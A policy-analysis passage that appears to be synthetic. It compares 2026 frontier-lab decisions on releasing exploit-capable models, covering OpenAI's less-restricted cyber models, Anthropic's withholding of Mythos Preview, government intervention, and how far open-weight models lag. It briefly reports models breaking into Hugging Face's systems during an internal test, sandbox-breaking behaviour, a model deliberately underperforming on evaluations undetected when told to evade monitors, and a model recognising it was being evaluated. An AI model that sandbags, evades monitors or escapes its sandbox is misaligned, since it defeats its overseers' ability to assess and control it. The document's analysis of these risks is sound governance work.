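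Reflection argues that releasing Beam adds little to the risk because comparable open-weight models already exist. It doesn't rely on the filter to justify the release. It also cautions that a better scaffold could raise Beam's score substantially, and that the challenges don't test attacks on well-defended real systems.

### OpenAI's model for security professionals

OpenAI took the opposite approach with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for approved security professionals. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI says it trained the model to be more capable at tasks such as finding zero-days and developing exploit chains, and also to refuse fewer high-risk requests.

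The change in willingness was dramatic. OpenAI measured how often each model would respond to requests for advanced security work, including exploit development.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, approved defenders, outside filters removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no difference on these requests, because the model itself still refused. Retraining the model raised the share of requests it answered from 2% to 95%. This measure doesn't show whether the answers worked, so the increase doesn't mean the model's hacking ability improved by as much. OpenAI had presented the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly as a more permissive model for specialised, authorised work.

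The evidence that GPT-5.6-Cyber is more skilled than GPT-5.6 Sol is mixed. It beat Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding serious zero-days and judging their severity. It did worse on another internal test, of finding and reporting flaws, and OpenAI attributes this to the model's shorter reports. It also did worse on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. Its gains may not come entirely from greater skill, because it tends to reason longer and uses more tokens.

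The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* concludes that the main change was in compliance rather than intelligence. The published results support this. OpenAI says the model improved on some of the tasks it was trained for, but not enough to move from the High level to Critical.

OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to search real software for vulnerabilities. The model found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could have combined, and Google fixed the one that OpenAI describes in detail. OpenAI reports more than 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel of a popular operating system as well. These discoveries are useful, but they don't show that the special training was necessary, because OpenAI doesn't compare the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same searches.

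### Arguments for improving the ability

A working exploit proves that a flaw is serious, which is valuable when models flag thousands of suspected vulnerabilities, far more than people can check quickly. It is also much harder for a maintainer to dispute than a severity score. The best counterargument is that a failed attempt doesn't prove a flaw is harmless, because another model or a patient person may still succeed. Opus 4.7, for example, tends to give up early, so its failures can be unreliable evidence.

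Exploits could also help maintainers decide what to repair first. When one kernel has hundreds of flaws, it makes sense to start with those that an exploit has shown an attacker can use. But an exploit written in a laboratory doesn't show how many people run the affected software or whether attackers can reach it, and both matter to the ranking. People also have to check the findings and write or review the fixes. If there are too few people to do this, adding staff would help more than a better ranking. The work also produces a collection of working exploits for unpatched software, which someone could steal.

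Defenders can also use exploits to test patches. If an exploit still works after the fix, the fix has failed, and CWE-bench grades repairs partly in this way. But a proof of concept, such as an input that crashes the program, is often enough. If that input no longer causes a crash after the fix, the maintainer has learned much of what a full exploit would have shown. Full exploits are more useful for testing mitigations, which are supposed to protect a program even when a flaw remains. Neither kind of test can rule out another route to the same flaw.

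OpenAI's main argument is that defenders should have the best tools first, because it expects attackers to use AI on a large scale. Governments partly agree. In the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the heads of five allied countries' cyber agencies warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. CyberScoop reports that they expected advanced hacking abilities to become widely available within the year despite developers' restrictions, though the statement cites no secret evidence for this.

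If rivals and hostile states will have models that write exploits anyway, a developer that declines to train them mostly weakens its own side. The Next Web calls OpenAI's bet reasonable but unfalsifiable, since nobody can prove that defenders got the tools at the right moment. A more direct objection is that Mythos Preview led its rivals in exploit writing without special training for it, so a developer may be able to keep up through general progress alone. And if every developer trains for exploitation because it expects the others to, together they may make the danger arrive sooner.

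Carlini and colleagues expect language models to eventually become an essential part of defence, as fuzzers have. Fuzzers are tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. When security researchers first used them, some people feared that attackers would gain most, and attackers did use them. Carlini and colleagues think attackers could have the advantage with language models in the short term if developers release the models carelessly. The comparison with fuzzers is better support for training models to find flaws than for training them to write exploits, because fuzzers find crashes but do not turn them into exploits.

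### Theft, misuse and spread

A model trained to write exploits is more valuable to steal, and easier for a thief to use if its developer has already trained it to refuse less. Developers can also copy a stronger model's behaviour without stealing its files, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies jointly warned that companies based in China were doing this to American models on an industrial scale, according to the NSA's *News & Highlights*.

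Specific accusations are harder to establish. A White House adviser said that the Chinese company Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, objected that Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, which was too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it.

Supporters of deliberate training can answer that theft is a risk with any leading model. If exploit skill arises from general training, a thief who takes an ordinary model gets much of that skill anyway, so the remedy is better security. This reply is strong for a model like Mythos Preview but weaker for one that its developer has deliberately made more skilled and more compliant.

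A model can be misused without being stolen, because an approved customer can be dishonest or lose control of an account. The number of people with indirect access can also grow quickly. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI is letting companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build its models into their own products and services. OpenAI replies that it checks identities, monitors use and requires individual users to have hardware security keys. It adds that refusing defenders has a downside too. The extortion case from 2025 also shows that criminals can do damage with a model that nobody trained for the purpose.

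OpenAI also acknowledges that a model with reduced safeguards may itself act in ways nobody intended. It says GPT-5.6-Cyber played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. But the models involved in the accidents of July 2026 were skilled at hacking and ran with some safeguards off, and both are true of GPT-5.6-Cyber by design. OpenAI advises customers to isolate the model from sensitive systems and the open internet.

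One argument against training models to write exploits is that other developers soon reproduce what leading developers achieve, so deliberate training could shorten the time before everyone has the ability. The usual answer is that general progress will spread the ability regardless. This may be true, but it also weakens the case for deliberate training, because defenders would then get the ability from ordinary models anyway, and the training would only give it to them sooner. Whether that is worth the risk depends on how much sooner the training produces a useful skill and how long attackers take to obtain the same skill.

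On the evidence so far, training models to write exploits brings only a small gain. Opus 5 went from 2 successful runs on ExploitBench to 99 without cyber training, and GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse on the same benchmark than the general model it was built from. Security researchers had complained to OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing requests, but a developer can address that complaint without making the model better at exploitation. OpenAI could test this by training a version of GPT-5.6 Sol only to refuse less, then giving the same professionals both that version and GPT-5.6-Cyber.

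## How results have shaped release decisions

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have written policies for deciding who may use a model that can write exploits, and with what safeguards. In 2026, these policies determined less about releases than their wording suggests. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public although its policy didn't require it to. Five months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public after giving it the highest risk rating in its policy.

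### The written rules

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer must add protections. The table compares their cyber thresholds with Anthropic's approach and the European Union's code of practice.

| Rule | Cyber threshold | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Protect the model from theft, and have strong safeguards before public release or large-scale internal use |
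| OpenAI, Critical | The model can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, then apply them during development too |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Without safeguards, the model may pose "heightened risk of severe harm" through cyberattacks | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level before outside release, and protect the model from theft |
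| Anthropic | None among the risks it assessed under its policy for Mythos Preview | Nothing specific to cyber |
| EU code of practice | Developers set their own levels for cyber offence | Document how they assess and reduce the risk |

At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group weighs test results along with other evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. A score above a preset level suggests that a model may have crossed a threshold but doesn't prove that it has.

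*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. The first criticism is partly fair, because the zero-day exploits against well-defended systems that OpenAI included under High in December 2025 sound much like Critical. The main difference is that a Critical model can develop such exploits for many important systems without a person's help. The second criticism is now less convincing, because a model reached Critical within seventeen months of the framework's publication.

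Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, its deployment safeguards apply only to outside release, not to internal use or further development. OpenAI's safeguards for its Critical level also cover development. The accident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems happened during an internal test, which shows why covering development matters.

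Both companies also consider what their rivals have released. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind reasons that if similar public models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. If several developers apply this reasoning in turn, the least careful of them can weaken protections across the industry, even though the reasoning is sound for any single release.

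Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's framework for meeting these obligations covers cyber offence alongside weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also describes how OpenAI will report on its models, respond to incidents and take outside advice. Developers still set the levels, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

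### How Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview

Anthropic grew cautious about Mythos Preview before it had detailed cyber results, because early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable in general. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems.

Anthropic's usual tests were of limited help because Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on most of them. It also scored high on the Firefox test, but almost every successful exploit used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models.

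The search of current software was more persuasive. Carlini and colleagues report that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when asked to. They expect defenders to gain most in the end, but warn that "the transitional period may be tumultuous regardless".

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity. Anthropic attributes the decision largely to the model's cyber skills. It also says in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risk.

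Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed the risks from known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. It judged catastrophic risk to be low overall. It covered cyber ability in a separate part of the system card and set no threshold for it, so the policy did not require the restriction.

The policy didn't catch the danger that worried Anthropic most. One could conclude that it failed, though its wording better fits the reading that Anthropic wrote it for something worse. It uses "catastrophic" for harms such as threats to human existence or the breakdown of global systems, and a wave of break-ins could do great damage without reaching that level. Either way, Anthropic had not committed itself to restricting the next model with similar skills, or said what result would allow it to lift the restriction.

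For the approved organisations, Anthropic monitored three categories of request but blocked none of them, so its main protection was its choice of organisations. The first category covers uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms. The second, which includes exploit development, covers work that has some legitimate uses but could cause significant harm. The third covers common and mostly harmless work, such as looking for vulnerabilities. For public models with strong cyber skills, Anthropic planned to block the first category completely and the second in many or most cases.

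Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, supported the decision and compared it with OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2, an early language model. He thought OpenAI had acted on a general fear that turned out to be unfounded, whereas releasing Mythos Preview would have given any attacker with a credit card a supply of zero-day exploits. The comparison is fair on the available evidence, because Anthropic could point to working exploits. It is less clear whether a public release with safeguards would have been acceptable, because Anthropic didn't try one.

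Other critics objected to how Anthropic followed its own policy, which requires it to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changes its assessment of risk. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company missed the deadline. Anthropic treated 7 April as the date of deployment, but the critique cites evidence that many of its launch partners had already used the model for weeks. If access for partners counts as deployment, a restricted release can begin before outsiders have any account of the risks.

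### Why OpenAI released GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview each initially completed AISI's simulated attack on a company in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI nevertheless made GPT-5.5 generally available with safeguards, and offered approved security professionals a separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that refused fewer requests.

Part of the explanation is that the two models differed more at writing exploits, the skill that most concerned Anthropic. Mythos Preview was far ahead on ExploitBench, but the two were close on ExploitGym's broader count, so this difference can't be the whole explanation.

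The companies had also prepared differently. OpenAI's policy allows it to release a High model once its safeguards reduce the risk enough. In February, it had deployed the first model it treated as High, and it says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later launch. In April, Anthropic was still developing the safeguards it wanted for its next public models. A developer has to choose who can use a model unless it trusts its filters enough to offer the model to everyone.

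OpenAI's filters kept GPT-5.5 from making any progress in ExploitGym, which is some evidence that they worked. But the tasks in those runs openly asked for exploits, so the result is weaker evidence that the filters would stop attackers who hide their purpose.

Another argument for general release is that a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers cyber misuse relatively low-stakes because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before it grew, and the developer could then withdraw the model. This option is an advantage over open-weight models, but it is less reassuring for exploit writing than for many other uses, because an attacker keeps a finished exploit after losing access to the model.

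Commercial interests may have contributed to both decisions. OpenAI could earn money from a general release, and Molyneux suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power for one. The companies' stated reasons may still be true. But no outside rule required them to treat similar results the same way, and each judged its model against a policy it had written.

### Identity-checked access

Developers can also block risky requests from the public and allow some of them for people whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI's policy recognises this as a safeguard. Developers can establish that a release is safe enough in three ways: by showing that the people who get access won't use it to cause severe harm, that refusals hold up against attempts to get around them, or that monitoring catches misuse before the harm becomes unacceptable.

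Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program, which Cheng and colleagues say lets the company "more aggressively block potentially malicious cyber threats" without cutting off people who use Claude to protect their own software. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, offers approved defenders several levels of access and includes the specialised models.

These programmes may leave legitimate users without approval, such as independent researchers and volunteer maintainers, worse off than before. When approved defenders have their own route, a developer can block more requests from everyone else with fewer complaints. Large companies can more easily prove who they are and why they need the model, but small volunteer projects maintain some of the software most in need of checking.

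The blocked category also includes useful work. Some researchers write exploits to convince maintainers that a flaw is serious, and Anthropic planned to block exploit writing in most cases. These researchers may be allowed to search for a flaw but not to prove that it matters. Anthropic can't easily distinguish them from attackers by their requests alone, which is the strongest reason for checking identities.

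Approval alone doesn't always get defenders the help they need. GPT-5.6 Sol still refused nearly all advanced security requests from approved defenders, who also needed a differently trained model.

OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra's safeguards would at first cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". They might stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks with no obvious connection to security, and interrupt agents that run for a long time. If the monitoring system pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In software that calls the model directly, the task stops, so the safeguards are more disruptive for people who have automated their work.

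OpenAI gives no estimate of how much legitimate work it expected to interrupt. Without one, outsiders can't compare the burden on defenders with the misuse prevented. A developer could publish the share of appeals that succeed and how long applicants wait for approval without helping attackers much.

### From Mythos 5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

In June, Anthropic released one new model as two products. It gave Mythos 5, with relevant safeguards lifted, to a few trusted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 for general use, with extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as cybersecurity. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 was available to subscribers and pay-per-use developers, and that Anthropic did not consider the precautions perfect.

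This solved a commercial problem that the April restriction had created, because Anthropic could now sell its most capable model for other work while limiting access to the cyber skills. But the arrangement depends on the safeguards, since people outside the programme now use the same underlying model. In November Anthropic announced another pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

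OpenAI took longer over Astra than over GPT-5.5, and the record of its decision is unusually detailed:

- On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before.
- On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that its largest planned training run of one kind was on hold.
- On 28 August, it restarted a large run that it had paused, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.
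- On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical and judged that the safeguards were good enough for release.
- On 3 September, it released the model.

The Critical rating was based on expert testing as well as benchmarks. OpenAI had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found unknown vulnerabilities in both and combined them into working attacks. It also used two zero-days in a test that OpenAI had meant to cover known flaws.

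OpenAI's policy requires it to halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI considered the safeguards ready by the time it rated Astra Critical, so the requirement never stopped all work on the model. The partial pauses in August were costly and probably served much of the same purpose. But a company that controls when a rating becomes official can also control whether the halt ever applies. It would be safer to start the halt when the company first can't rule out Critical.

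OpenAI's rules were also unfinished. In 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra using the same two-part definition as in 2025 and did not mention completing a revision.

OpenAI relied heavily on tests of its safeguards to justify the release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get past its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests were deliberately difficult, and the test covered only one layer of protection, since separate filters and monitoring also apply, so these figures don't measure how often real attackers would succeed. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's advanced cyber abilities, with approved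 defenders to follow.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that, in tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. This could undermine any policy that depends on test scores. It probably mattered little for Astra's cyber rating, which was already at the top level, but it would matter more for a model that scored just below a threshold. OpenAI's policy is to find a test that overcomes such underperformance, or else to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

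AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of the Claude model Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This weakens the evidence that the model behaves well, though it doesn't show that the model is hiding its cyber skills.

On 5 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model for vulnerability research (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026). Twelve days later it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Both are rated Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Sol as the company's "go-to model for everyday work", so an ordinary product had the Critical rating eleven weeks after the first model received it.

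| Model | Announced or released | Public access | Access for approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None | Monitored but not blocked |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Fable 5, with cyber tasks blocked | Mythos 5, with relevant safeguards lifted |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Yes, with safeguards | Advanced cyber abilities, for testers first |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November | Yes, with safeguards | Daybreak |

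By the autumn, the two companies had converged on offering the public a powerful model with restricted cyber abilities and giving approved professionals less restricted access. A high exploit-writing score no longer led a developer to withhold a model, but it did mean the developer needed better evidence about the model's safeguards, which are harder for outsiders to test than its ability.

OpenAI was also improving its protections before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes measures that OpenAI published on 18 November for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains models without internet access, and its systems automatically stop the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. They can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though the total delay depends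 on how quickly monitoring detects a problem. In August, OpenAI had aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes and allowed staff another 30 to rule out a false alarm.

### The US government steps in

In June 2026, the US government began to influence releases directly, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

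The withdrawn models were most likely Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. Both companies' models were strong at hacking, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity, so cyber ability is a plausible but unstated reason for the government's concern. Export controls don't depend on a model crossing a published test threshold. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders can't check which cyber results officials considered or how much weight they gave them, so these results are not an established reason for the withdrawal.

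Lawfare calls the outcome a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. With a formal licensing system, a developer knows what it must show and can usually appeal. Without one, it may agree to a request because it fears a worse response to its next model. Officials could also favour a company for political reasons, and secrecy would make this hard to detect. If Mythos 5 was one of the withdrawn models, the defenders using it to find flaws lost access for 19 days.

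The case for government power is that the people harmed by a bad release mostly aren't the developer's customers and have no say in its decision. Governments may also know about threats that a company doesn't, and they can act against a developer that refuses to be careful. The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, which suggests the government didn't intend a permanent ban. Its reasons might have been good, but the objection is that outsiders can't tell whether they were.

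A similar objection applies to developers. Anthropic chose which organisations would receive protection first, and OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical and that its own safeguards were sufficient. Each company had large commercial interests in its decisions. The critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that company's new governance section "thin". A developer can also rewrite its policy when the rules become inconvenient, whereas a government usually has to follow a public process to change a law.

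Developers can reply that they understand their models best and can act before any law exists. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using it, and two months before the executive order. A regulator starting from nothing could hardly have acted so fast. But this argument supports letting developers impose restrictions quickly much more than it supports letting them alone decide when a model is safe enough to release.

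In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to set binding safety and security requirements and to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release. It also wants governments to help give defenders access to advanced AI during what it calls a "defender's window". Such rules would suit OpenAI if they matched what it already does, though that is no reason to reject them.

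The most useful reform would be for any company or government that restricts or approves a model to state which ability caused concern, which tests were used and what would change the decision, while keeping exploit details secret. OpenAI came closest to doing this with Astra, and the US government fell furthest short in June. The EU's approach has a clearer legal basis, but the Commission's enforcement powers are too new to judge whether it would handle an urgent case well.

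### Withholding cryptographic findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, and withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms from the public.

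The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned. They also restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

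Outsiders have more reason to believe this announcement than they had to believe some of Anthropic's claims in April. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat either. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

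The case for secrecy is stronger here than for most software flaws. A maintainer can often fix a faulty program with one update, but replacing an algorithm may mean changing many products that depend on it. Publishing the method early would leave users exposed until those changes were made. Naming the algorithms could also help attackers choose targets for their own models.

Secrecy, however, makes it harder for an organisation that can't replace all its cryptography at once to decide which parts to replace first. It also prevents independent researchers from checking how serious the weaknesses are or looking for related ones. The companies reduced these problems by identifying standards that remain safe, so defenders know what to move to even if they don't know exactly what is wrong with their current cryptography.

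The US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. The agency has a legitimate interest in protecting American networks, but it also collects foreign intelligence and could benefit from weaknesses that others don't know about. The companies have a commercial interest in continuing the research, so neither side is ideally placed to decide alone how long the findings should stay secret.

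*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. The announcement supports this point, since two companies found weaknesses separately and a third developer might do the same and tell no one. Keeping the methods secret gives users time to change their cryptography, but the companies can't know how much time.

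## How far open-weight models trail

Anthropic could choose who used Claude Mythos Preview because people can reach a closed model only through services its developer controls. That choice protects the public until someone publishes the weights of a model that writes exploits about as well. Anyone can then copy the model and run it in private, where its developer can't monitor requests, ban users or withdraw it. The downloaded model keeps its built-in refusals, but people who have the weights can often remove them. How much time a restricted release gives defenders therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

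UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

### Calculating the lag

To calculate a lag, testers give an open-weight model the same tasks as a series of closed models, find the first closed model that scored about as well, and compare the release dates:

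lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model with a similar score

For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On 70 of UK AISI's self-contained hacking tasks, it scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, in February. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, in November 2025.

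These figures describe the best open-weight model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other that UK AISI tested, was five months behind on the self-contained tasks. It did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leading model for cyber tasks.

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in ability if the trend is known. UK AISI estimated in February that time horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind would have about 55% of the leader's time horizon, and one seven months behind would have about 36%. If the lag stays the same, open-weight models are improving as fast as closed ones, and each new level of ability reaches the public after the same delay.

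The estimated lag also depends on whether a model is dated from its announcement or from the release of its weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The later date matters for attackers who want to work unobserved. The lag also grows when a closed developer releases a better model and shrinks when an open-weight developer does, so two careful estimates made a month apart can differ.

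### Why the answer changes with the test

GLM-5.2 was further behind on the simulated network than on the shorter tasks, but UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks. UK AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls partway lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar difference between cyber skills and general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber skills as level with those of Opus 4.6, released four months before it, but its overall ability as level with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed the leading models by about two months less in cyber skills than in overall ability.

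Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, was comparatively weak at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests of the model by the UK and US government institutes. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average ExploitBench score for the leading US models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
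|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, vulnerabilities with arbitrary code execution (of 41) | – | 0 | 20 |
| The Last Ones, average steps completed (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, so Kimi K3 was only about three months behind if a single complete attack counts as catching up. But in July Kimi K3 still could not achieve arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, which Mythos Preview could already do in April, so the lag on that skill was longer than three months and still growing.

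CAISI usually combines many tests into one score, on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Kimi K3's score had a wide margin of error because it was based on ExploitBench alone.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason why the model scores well on general tests but poorly on cyber ones. Moonshot may have trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming, which would have taught it little about exploits. This explanation assumes that Moonshot copied Claude, as the White House alleges, but that allegation is disputed.

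Faults in the test software can matter more than the choice of test. Japan's AI Safety Institute first gave GLM-5.3 an average of 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, far below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 vulnerabilities. After the institute corrected how its software handled the model's earlier reasoning and ran both models again, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. A lag calculated from the first scores would have wrongly suggested that open-weight models were getting worse.

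Testers usually give every model the same number of tokens, so their comparisons don't account for differences in price. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full-length run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though many of those runs would probably fail at the same point.

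In *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, Johnson (2026) quotes Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW as saying that cheap models can "leapfrog the big frontier model" when given more time. Ziegler says that six months earlier, an open model would have got lost on a long task. A lag measured with runs of equal length may therefore overstate how far behind an attacker with a fixed amount of money would be, since the same money pays for a longer run on a cheaper model.

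### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's forecast

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that "those models have now arrived". Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3 about a month earlier. If GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos Preview, it arrived at least two months before the earliest date Anthropic had forecast.

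CAISI had published its own assessment on 17 September, calling GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 was about one step short of Mythos Preview when both were scored on single attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 out of 16 over single runs without automatic reminders. The Japanese institute measured 8.34 for GLM-5.3 with one attempt at each vulnerability, and Z.ai's own figure is about 8.70. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a higher score, about 9.8 according to 日本時事新聞, but it counted the best of three attempts at each vulnerability.

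Other tests put it further behind or slightly ahead:

- On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, compared with 83% for Mythos Preview in April. This is weak evidence of equality, because CyberGym requires only a crash.
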